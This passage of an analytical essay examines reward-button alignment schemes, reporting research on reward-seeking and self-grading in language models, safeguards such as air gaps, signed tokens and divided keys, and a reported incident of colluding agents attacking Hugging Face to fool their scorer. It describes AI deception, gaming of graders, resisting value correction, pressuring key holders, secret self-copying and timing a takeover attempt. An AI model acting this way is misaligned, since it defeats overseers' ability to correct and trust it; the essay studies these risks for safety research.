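Developers could freeze the agent's value function after the third press. Setting the signal through the wire would then not change its desires, however often it did so. But the agent would also keep any mistaken desires it had already learned, such as a liking for videos of presses. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls these dangers over-sculpting, where too much updating fits an agent's desires to every flaw in the reward function, and under-sculpting, where too little updating leaves it to extrapolate from half-formed desires. He thinks switching off the updates at a set time is too crude, but he has no neat alternative.

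### An agent that judges by its present standards

Turner's robot avoids the button because it judges the result by what it cares about now. Everitt and colleagues give a formal version of this idea. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at that step. An ordinary agent at step $k$ tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

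where $m$ is the last step. It can raise this sum by improving the world or by changing $\Theta_t$ to something easier to satisfy. An agent that uses its current reward function maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent now scores every future state with the function it has when it chooses, so switching to a more generous function later would not raise those scores.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such agents with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. For the ordinary agent, one such path runs through the future reward function. Because an arrow shows only a possible effect, a diagram can rule out such a reason but can't confirm one.

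Their grid of rocks and diamonds shows what different agents would do. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user on one tile will correct the function if the agent passes by, and on two other tiles the agent can change the rewards itself. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, with room for all of them in the goal area. The ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything, for 3 points a step. If it collected only the rocks, it would get 2, and if it let the user correct the function and collected only the diamond, it would get 1.

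An agent that uses its current reward function leaves the payment tiles alone, but if it foresees that its later self will follow a corrected function, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions. That agent has no reason to seek or avoid correction, and in their example it ends up collecting diamonds, as the designers intended.

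Turner's robot is like the agent that walks around the user. It avoids the button so that it will keep caring about trash, and it would have the same reason to avoid an operator who wanted to change what it cares about. This is good if training gave it the right values. But if it had learned to like trash being out of sight, and swept some of it under the sofa, it would protect that preference too.

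The results depend on assumptions that the robot may not meet. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might otherwise change its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate. Since a reward button can't score imagined futures, Byrnes's agent has to rely on its learned value function, which may contain errors.

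An agent that leaves the reward function alone may still give it false information. In another of the grids, the agent can see only four tiles and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It covers its view with them, walks to the goal area, and collects the highest possible reward. One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, since an agent that has put up fake diamonds may know there are no real ones. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs. A person with a button sees only what the agent puts in front of them, so an agent that wants presses can still gain by fooling that person.

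Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats feedback as evidence of what the user really wants. De Font Reaulx proposes a similar account of value in general, in which reward signals are observations and not the target. Someone who wants a donut, then reads that it has 600 calories, may want it less without taking a bite. An agent that treated reward as evidence would see a press it had forced as a poor sign that its work was good. But the designer must tell the agent how to interpret the evidence, including evidence it has tampered with. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate people to learn more about their wishes.

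### Hiding the button

If a visible press teaches the agent to want presses, the operator could try to hide the button. Byrnes describes how this might work for an agent that writes emails. When the agent clicks "send", the operator sometimes pauses it, then reads and scores the email. The agent gets its reward as soon as it resumes, so the credit goes to sending the email. Byrnes thinks sending a good email would feel satisfying to the agent, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

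One reader thought this was clearly the better plan because the agent would learn to value its work, as Turner expects, and would protect that value by leaving the button alone if it later discovered it. Byrnes agrees that an advanced agent would almost certainly understand its own values and want to keep them, but he expects this agent to have learned to value seeming to do the task.

The score depends on what the operator notices. Suppose the agent sometimes invents figures in its emails, and the operator always spots the crude inventions but never the subtle ones. The subtle ones then bring as much reward as honest work, while the crude ones bring none. An agent that can tell them apart will learn to avoid only the crude ones. Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught.

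He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and he thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is like this. An operator who scores emails also gives this kind of reward, because the operator can't reward the thought behind them. In his theory of the brain, people's social rewards work differently because they respond to thoughts. Someone can feel proud or ashamed just by imagining what a friend would think, even if the friend will never know.

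Byrnes expects small deceptions to grow into large ones, until the agent tries to secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power. He doesn't claim to know what it would use them for. With the visible button, the operator at least knows what the agent is after.

The claim that an agent would go from inventing figures to secretly copying itself onto the internet is a prediction about how it generalises. A reader pointed out that students who are punished for cheating may conclude that cheating is wrong, or they may wait until the teacher leaves the room. Byrnes thinks rewarding outward behaviour favours the second lesson, because an agent that cheats only when it can get away with it collects all the reward an honest agent does and more. This seems right if the agent can predict the operator's mistakes, but it is less clear if those mistakes are rare and look random.

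### Which motives survive training

Credit assignment explains what one reward strengthens, and a related argument concerns which motives would survive thousands of rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that keeping track of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have developed this kind of reasoning into what they call the behavioral selection model, in which a motive gains influence when training selects the behaviour that the motive produces.

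Suppose an agent sometimes pursues the task and sometimes pursues whatever the operator will reward. In this example, with invented figures, the odds that it pursues what the operator will reward rather than the task start at 1 to 1,000. When the operator judges correctly, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so the odds don't change. But each time the operator rewards bad work, the odds rise by 1%. After 1,000 such mistakes, they have grown about 21,000 times, to about 21 to 1.

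An operator who presses a button once a year, after careful checks, will never make 1,000 mistakes, but a language model trained on automatically scored problems may encounter that many scoring errors in a single run. Selection is therefore a serious worry for language models but has little effect in Byrnes's example, where a few presses set the agent's goal and the result depends on what gets credited for the reward. Selection also can't favour the press over the signal, or the reverse, because an agent that wants either will earn the same reward as long as the room is secure.

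A developer can't simply penalise the unwanted motive. Højmark's group argue in *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* that it's structurally impossible to reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. A capable reward-seeker would work out which behaviour earned such a reward and produce it.

### Models that grade themselves

The simplest experiments give a model direct control of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* begins with a proof. Suppose an agent can always take an action that brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work never brings more than some smaller $r$. Manipulating the reward now then beats honest work by at least $1-r$, whatever the discount factor, so even an agent with no interest in the future would do it. A locked room is meant to block that action, so that the proof no longer applies.

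The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the first condition, the model received an external score as its reward. In the second, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, its own grade was the reward. Training ran for 500 rounds with a model-free method that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely.

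When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' actual score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was only about 0.05. When the actual score was the reward, it reached about 0.20. Llama's self-grades on summaries averaged 0.92 above the actual score when they counted toward the reward and 0.55 above it when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right answers are clearer. Mistral graded its arithmetic too highly but still got 75% of the answers right.

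This is good evidence that reward strengthens a model's tendency to inflate its own scores when it can practise doing so from the first round, but it doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Training can make any action more likely, including writing down a high number, and Turner would expect the same of a robot that bumps into the button early. Aslanides's grid-world agent, which went straight for the tile that rewrote its inputs, doesn't show that training makes an agent want reward either, because Aslanides had already made reward its goal by designing it to choose the plans with the highest predicted reward.

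### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change only what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, ran experiments of this kind. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

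The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what graders reward. They didn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may then suspect a test. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information, so the models had no example to imitate.

Their first attempts gave confusing results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and after it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law. So in the main experiments the documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader liked a feature $f$ and the other authority $D$ disliked it, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produced the feature:

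$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers its opposite. A positive gap shows that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, without safety training. On harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents put other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less.

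The researchers then made the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so most of its gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

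Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks where it learned to alter the tests. In one of the style comparisons, the trained version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. In a similar experiment with the model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

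These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument. If training had only strengthened o3's habits of solving problems, a new belief about the grader shouldn't have changed whether it kept a promise. The results are easier to reconcile with his actual claim, that reward won't be what an agent *primarily* values. The researchers compared the grader with only three other authorities, so something they didn't test might have influenced o3 more.

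The method has weaknesses too. The researchers had to adjust the documents repeatedly to get reliable results, and most of the tasks were short. When they tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right one, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Invented documents can also have strange effects. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* describes a version of Kimi that learned that a high test score would lead developers to erase some of its knowledge. It sometimes believed they had already done so, and did badly because it thought it was no longer clever enough.

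Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also reported that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model was using the representation, but a model can think about its grader without wanting to please it.

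### From graders to buttons

A language model's training resembles Byrnes's hidden button more than the visible one. After the model finishes its answer, a program computes the reward and adjusts the model, which doesn't see either step. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the o3 research, describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number and also shown a stray note about a grader that rewards even ones. It answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but it fits Byrnes's prediction that such training teaches an agent to produce whatever will get a good score.

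The resemblance is limited because o3 was trained on a vast amount of human text before any reinforcement learning, including text about exams, graders and cheating. It could connect its later training to ideas it had already learned. The growing gap during o3's training fits Byrnes's expectation that his argument will apply more to language models as they get more reinforcement learning, but this evidence comes from a single run.

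The experiments also don't show whether o3 wants something like the press or something like the signal. Redwood Research distinguishes an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score from one that wants the training update that normally follows. The first resembles an agent that wants the operator to press the button, and developers could satisfy it without changing the model. The documents about o3's grader don't separate these wants, because a high score normally leads to an update. Researchers could try to separate them with documents describing a grader whose high scores no longer lead to updates.

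The results also don't show why o3 sides with the grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that developers leave some other goal intact. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* suggests that today's models mostly want the approval itself, but concedes that the results fit both explanations. To tell them apart, it proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would keep pleasing a grader it believed had no such power.

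The dispute between Byrnes and cousin_it needs a different experiment, because developers normally stop adjusting a language model's values once they deploy it. The experiment would need an agent that plans with a learned value function and keeps learning. The agent would earn several visible button presses, learn how the wire works, and then get its first chance to short it. Leaving the wire alone would support Byrnes, provided the agent would have taken the same chance to get the button pressed.

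## What air gaps, cryptographic tokens and divided keys protect

An operator who can't tell whether an agent wants the button press, the reward signal or the task can still try to keep the agent from seizing the reward. Perfect security would work whatever the agent wanted, but real security measures protect only some parts of the reward channel.

The reward channel has four parts. The operator sees evidence about the agent's work, such as a report, a bank balance or the finished app. The operator decides whether to reward the agent. That decision has to reach the agent's computer, through a button and a wire or by some other means. Finally, code in the computer registers the signal and sets the reward. An agent that controls any one of these parts can get a reward it hasn't earned.

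Most experiments in reinforcement learning assume that the whole feedback channel is secure. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the "secure feedback assumption" and describe a simulated world without it. The simulation stored the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could pick up. An agent trained on this reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect. A second agent, which chose each action for its immediate effect on the feedback, collected apples until it happened to come close to a block, and then took the block. A third agent, which learned by imitating a demonstrator, left the blocks alone.

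In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a fictional company trains an AI called Alex and leaves several parts of its reward channel open to tampering. Alex might edit the record of its actions before the evaluators read it, or change the scoring software so that a click on "thumbs down" counts as "thumbs up". It might also bribe an employee to alter its rewards. The essay treats such tampering as more speculative than exploiting the evaluators' biases, because people who discovered it would be alarmed and would probably penalise it heavily.

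### A guarded button and an air-gapped bunker

Guards around a reward button protect the button, but not the wire outside the room or the computer that receives the signal.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a similar case, in which a sensor counts the paperclips an agent makes and sends the count to the agent's computer, which uses it as the reward. The agent can raise the count by making more paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by writing a higher number directly into the computer. Holtman considers the last the worst, because the agent might destroy safety software while gaining access to the number. He proposes strong encryption for the link between the sensor and the computer, and burglar alarms around both.

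The reward function would also cap the count, so that tampering could never bring the agent more than some total $B$, and subtract a penalty whenever an alarm went off. Suppose the penalty is 200 times $B$ and a tampering plan has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms. The plan can gain at most $B$, while the expected penalty is twice $B$, so the agent leaves the sensor alone. Tampering can raise the agent's expected reward only if the chance of setting off an alarm is below 0.5%.

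This shows that an alarm can deter an agent even if the alarm usually fails. But a very high penalty gives the agent a reason to build defences against anyone who might set off the alarms by accident, which Holtman says could endanger bystanders. The deterrent works only on an agent that predicts the penalty correctly. Byrnes's agent relies on a learned value function, so it might not be deterred by an alarm it had never experienced.

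Holtman proposes a decoy button for agents that learn to fool the alarms, with weaker protection and a reward larger than $B$. An agent that could get past the alarms would go for the decoy first, and pressing it would shut the agent down. An ordinary planning agent would foresee the shutdown and avoid the decoy, but Holtman designs his to plan as if the shutdown mechanism did not exist. The decoy therefore depends on the agent's design as well as the hardware.

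In the comments under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes described an underground bunker as an example of unusually good security. It would hold cryptographic reward tokens and have security cameras but no network connection. He said this would not work forever but would delay the catastrophe, "allowing more money to be made in the meantime".

The air gap prevents the agent from copying the tokens over a network. The agent itself remains outside the bunker and in contact with the world, because it needs a bank account, email and probably employees to earn $1 billion. Cohen's sealed room isolates the agent instead. With the bunker, somebody has to decide when a token leaves and carry it to the agent's computer. Making the bunker more secure gives the agent more to gain by influencing that person.

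### How a signed token works

With a cryptographic token, the operator can send a reward over a wire that nobody guards. One version uses digital signatures and works like this:

1. Before training begins, the operator generates a pair of linked numbers, a signing key and a verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but only someone with the signing key can make one.
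2. The operator keeps the signing key in the bunker. The developers put the verification key in the agent's reward function.
3. When the operator is satisfied with the work, they write a short message such as "token 17, for this agent", sign it and send it.
4. The reward function checks the signature, checks that it hasn't already counted token 17, and sets the reward to 1.

The agent can read the verification key without being able to forge a token. Without a serial number on each token, the agent could save one genuine token and send it to the reward function repeatedly. The list of used numbers therefore has to be stored where the agent can't erase it.

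The operator could instead commit to a fixed stock of tokens, which is closer to Bostrom's proposal. Each token is a random secret number, and the reward function stores only a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is easy to compute from the number, but there is no known practical way to recover the number from the fingerprint. If each number is 256 bits long, an agent that made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in $10^{48}$ of finding a particular token.

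A thief who steals the signing key can make any number of tokens, whereas one who steals the stock of tokens gets only those that remain. The same difference matters if someone forces the operator to cooperate. Both versions also depend on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard but have not proved to be, though software mistakes are probably a greater danger.

Neither version protects the code that checks the token. The reward function contains an instruction to set the reward to 1 if the token is valid. An agent that could rewrite this instruction could remove the condition and get its reward without any token. Tokens make it less important to guard the wire, but someone still has to guard the agent's computer. In a reply under *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says developers could use cybersecurity to keep the agent away from its source code and reward channel, but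 that this defence wouldn't last against a superintelligence.

In Bostrom's version, the AI's built-in goal of getting the original numbers protects the check, but nobody knows how to install such a goal. Byrnes's agent would have to learn to want tokens by receiving them. After 17 tokens, it can't have learned to want the particular number in the 18th, which it has never seen. It can only value something the first 17 had in common, such as coming from the operator or passing the check. If it mostly valued passing the check, it would be strongly drawn to rewriting the check to accept every number. If it mostly valued seeing the operator hand over a token, it might leave the code alone and put pressure on the operator. Relying on a learned goal instead of an installed one therefore removes some of the protection Bostrom expected, even if the cryptography is just as good.

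### Undeserved payments

A valid token proves only that someone with access to the key or the stock released a reward, not that the agent deserved it. If the agent deceives the operator with a false report or threatens the operator's children, the token it receives is as valid as one earned through honest work.

Protecting the evidence means judging the agent by results it can't easily fake. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and finds small changes to the accounting program that inflate its reported profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to price, so the false profits go unnoticed for a long time. The owners could expose them by regularly selling everything, since assets listed at $1 million might fetch only $10. But selling that often would lose them too much money.

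Byrnes's offer includes a test of this kind, because the operator has to withdraw the $1 billion before the agent gets anything. A withdrawal shows that the money is real but reveals little about how the agent made it, so the operator still needs the year of checks.

Appointing better-informed judges also has limits. Cold Takes gives the hypothetical example of the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s, with the best scholars of the time as evaluators. The AI would have learned to satisfy those scholars even on questions where they were wrong, and the same applies to any final judge, however expert.

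Bostrom's scheme relies on the operator's ability to destroy the tokens, which helps a little against coercion. But the operator has to recognise an attempt to seize the tokens in time and be willing to act. An agent that had taken hostages could threaten to harm them if the operator destroyed the tokens. In arrangements that destroy tokens very readily, a false alarm would take away rewards the agent had earned and give it less reason to trust the operator.

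### Dividing the keys

An M-of-N scheme requires at least M of N key holders to agree before a token is released. Suppose the agent can corrupt each holder with probability $p$, and success with one holder doesn't make success with another more likely. The agent's chance of getting an undeserved token is then

$$P=\sum_{i=M}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{N-i}$$

If $p$ is 10%, a single operator gives way 10% of the time, while a scheme that needs three of five holders fails about 0.9% of the time. But if the agent becomes so persuasive or threatening that $p$ is 80%, the scheme fails about 94% of the time, which is worse than relying on one person. Requiring all five holders to agree would reduce this to 33%.

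Requiring every key holder to agree makes the reward for good work less reliable, though. Suppose each holder is independently available and willing to reward good work 90% of the time. A scheme that needs three of five holders then releases the reward about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a single operator and 59% for a scheme that needs all five. Three of five is therefore the better choice for an operator who needs the agent's trust, as long as most of the holders can resist the agent.

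These figures assume that the holders make mistakes independently. If they read the same report, one deception may work on all of them. A 5% chance that the report misleads everyone raises the failure rate of the three-of-five scheme from 0.9% to about 5.8%, and adding more holders can't bring it below 5%.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Decision | Delivery | Reward code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded button | Open | Open | Protects the button, and the wire if guards cover it | Open unless guards cover the computer |
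| Air-gapped bunker | Open | Open | Protects stored tokens and keys | Open, because the agent's computer is elsewhere |
| Signed or pre-committed tokens | Open | Open | Prevent forgery | Open to anyone who can rewrite the check |
| M-of-N scheme | Open if the holders share a source | Harder to corrupt one person at a time | Makes the theft of a single key useless | Open |

Divided keys can fail when the keyholders all rely on the same evidence, as a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows. On 21 February 2025, Bybit began what it thought was a routine transfer from an offline wallet. Several employees had to sign each such transaction, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They signed, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

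The key holders had been misled about the transaction they approved. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published the same day, suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Investigators later examined three signers' computers and traced the cause to the company that supplied the wallet software (The Hacker News, 2025). All the signers had therefore relied on one outside supplier to show them what they were signing. Each could also check the transaction on a separate hardware device, but an expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said they approved it without verifying the full details there.

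Offline storage and the need for several signatures didn't protect Bybit's money, because the attackers got the real signers to sign. An agent that wanted tokens could try the same approach. The Bybit signers could have avoided the loss by checking the exact description of the transaction on a second device that the attackers didn't control. Key holders who must decide whether an agent did good work have no such exact description to check, and if the agent wrote the only report, they have nothing to compare it with.

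In another way the comparison is too pessimistic. The signers at Bybit thought the transfer was routine, whereas an operator who releases a reward once a year after a long investigation has good reason to check it carefully. An operator who releases several tokens a day, as Bostrom's scheme might require, is much more like the signers.

### Persuading the people who pay

An agent that can persuade the operator to give it the reward doesn't have to deceive or threaten them. Kumar and colleagues observe that a human supervisor's feedback is easier to protect when the agent's task involves only inanimate objects than when it involves talking to the supervisor. Many of the jobs people would want a highly capable agent to do involve a lot of talking.

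Current AI systems are very persuasive in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted in text with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group instead talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

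The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and, in a further experiment, professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

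Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about human length, sent at human speed. Without those limits, the AI had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

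The main reason seems to be that faster, longer replies allow more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely detect inaccuracy, since their sense that the other party had made things up was nearly uncorrelated with the share of false claims in the conversation.

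In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, respondents from the first three experiments showed an AI effect on attitudes of 1.9 points, down from 12.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

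The fading of persuasion doesn't help an operator who hands over a token at the end of the conversation. But Byrnes's operator waits a year before pressing the button, which gives time to find fraud and would also let most of the effect of a single conversation wear off. The second benefit is much smaller if the agent talks to the operator throughout the year, and the study didn't test repeated persuasion of that kind.

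The results also suggest that the operator could protect their decision fairly easily by limiting how much and how fast the agent may write, and by having someone else check its claims before the operator reads them. This might remove the advantage the agent gets from writing so much. But the agent would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and the limits would make it less useful for any job that involves a lot of explanation.

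The study's participants were in a different position from a key holder. They were paid volunteers who talked to strangers about policy, and they weren't responsible for guarding anything. A key holder would know that the agent wanted a token and could refuse to discuss payment with it. Moving someone's opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale is also much less than getting them to break a rule they are employed to enforce. But the conversations were short, and an agent that worked with the same operator for years could learn far more about that person.

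Operators could also ask another AI for a second opinion. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers using two copies of the agent, one to propose a plan and the other to criticise it, and pressing the reward button of whichever is more convincing. He finds this idea more interesting than he used to, but he expects the copies to cooperate to take over the buttons instead, because both would benefit.

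### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on cybersecurity tasks with an automated scorer. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code, which it was supposed to obtain in one specified way. Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete that way.

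Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

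The agents' motive is the most relevant finding for reward hardware. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the success code for any of their tasks. They didn't simply submit the codes, because they believed the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to make the records appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

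A success code is a little like a reward token. Once the agents could produce the codes, they turned to the evidence. Properly signed tokens would have been harder to forge, because the information needed to check a signature isn't enough to make one. But an agent that couldn't forge a token would have at least as much reason to work on the evidence, since convincing the scorer would be the only way left to get the reward.

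The incident also supports Byrnes's doubts about using one agent to check another. Some agents agreed to run experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. But one researcher told the investigators that these models had been trained to collaborate in some situations. The agents also had no conflicting interests, unlike two debaters competing for one token.

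The comparison with a reward button has other weaknesses. No human operator was deciding whether to give a reward, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents that planned to falsify records wanted to trick the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records, rather than people. The agents could also reach outside systems, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a real air gap would hold. The investigation didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, so it leaves open whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake.

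The findings are less certain than most because the investigators had too much material to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to discover. The investigators found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these appeared to be small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases.

Their investigation covered events up to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has separately said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which makes it harder to blame the communication entirely on this one set of impossible tasks.

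### Only marginally better than a button on a wall?

Byrnes thinks tokens, even with an M-of-N scheme, are only marginally better than a button on a wall. He gives little argument for this, but the four parts of the channel provide a reason to agree with him. Tokens and bunkers mainly protect delivery, and a highly capable agent could instead influence what the operator sees or decides.

The best argument for secure hardware is that it guards against attacks on reward delivery, which may be the easiest to carry out unnoticed. An agent might be able to copy a token or short a wire in a few seconds without anyone's help. Deceiving or threatening several people would take longer, and any one of them might report it. Good hardware can therefore make seizing the reward channel less attractive by lengthening the agent's preparation and lowering its chance of success. The agent might keep cooperating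 at a level of ability where it would already have seized a simple button on a wall.

The reply is stronger if the operator also protects the other parts of the channel. Key holders could get their evidence from separate sources, wait before releasing a reward, and limit their contact with the agent. The reader who discussed the bunker with Byrnes thought that researchers who study how to use untrusted AI safely had given too little attention to keeping it away from its reward. Byrnes doesn't deny that security can delay the outcome, but he thinks it can't change it. The two views are compatible if the improvement the reader has in mind is only a delay.

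However, better hardware may make people the agent's main target. An agent that could quietly short a wire might have no immediate reason to threaten anyone, although it would later have a reason to stop people from repairing it. If the agent can only get a reward through three of five key holders, it has a reason to find out who they are and what they fear. Keeping their names secret would help, but an agent that works for the organisation may be able to identify them.

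None of these safeguards deals with power that the agent gathers elsewhere. Holtman points out that an agent with a perfectly protected computer could still build a second, more capable agent outside it. The second agent would probably have none of the first one's safety mechanisms, since they wouldn't help earn reward. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such agents unsolved.

Byrnes's billion-dollar task gives the agent unusually good opportunities for this. It would control large sums of money, hire people and buy computing power, all for legitimate reasons. Some of those resources could support a copy of the agent that the operator didn't know about. The tokens would still be safe in the bunker, and each reward might follow honest work. The operator would see nothing wrong with the reward channel until the agent was strong enough to force the key holders to open it.

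## How long the delay lasts and what it can be used for

If secure hardware can only keep the agent from seizing the button for a while, its value depends on how long the delay lasts and whether people can use that time to get something that still protects them after the hardware fails.

### A formula for the delay

A simple model gives a sense of how long the delay might be. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured an agent's odds of seizing a reward button. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9.) Suppose that growing ability doubles the agent's odds every $m$ months, and that better hardware divides them by $K$. If the odds against a plain button on a wall are $O_0$ today, the odds against the better hardware after $t$ months are

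$$O(t)=\frac{O_0}{K}\,2^{t/m}$$

The odds have to double $\log_2 K$ times to make up for the hardware, so the hardware delays any given level of danger by

$$D=m\log_2 K$$

With $m=4$, hardware that divides the odds by 10 gives a delay of about 13 months, and hardware that divides them by 1,000 gives about 40 months. Each further tenfold reduction in the odds adds about 13 months, but the odds still eventually pass any given level.

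Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of succeeding against the plain button today. That chance reaches 10% after about 14 months, or after 27 months if the hardware is ten times better and 54 if it is a thousand times better. But the operator doesn't know the starting chance, and if the true odds are a hundred times higher than the operator thinks, the danger arrives 27 months earlier than expected.

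$K$ also has to apply to the whole reward channel. Suppose half of the agent's odds of success come from stealing a token and half from deceiving or threatening the operator. Cryptography that makes theft a thousand times harder then only halves the total, which adds four months of delay instead of 40.

The agent might also wait after an attempt has become worthwhile. The earlier thresholds compared an immediate attempt with cooperating forever, but an agent whose odds of success are growing can cooperate now and try later. For example, suppose the patient agent from the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.999, takes one step per day and its odds double every four months. If there is a 1% risk each day that the operator ends the arrangement, the agent does best to wait until its chance of success is about 17%. If the daily risk is 0.1%, it does best to wait until that chance is about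 86%. Convincing the agent that it is safe from being switched off therefore delays the attempt by about 20 months, but the attempt will then probably succeed.

### What would break the formula

The agent's ability might level off. If its odds of seizing a plain button never rose above 100 to 1 in its favor, hardware with a $K$ of 1,000 would hold them at or below 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance, and the agent that waits for a 17% chance of success would never try.

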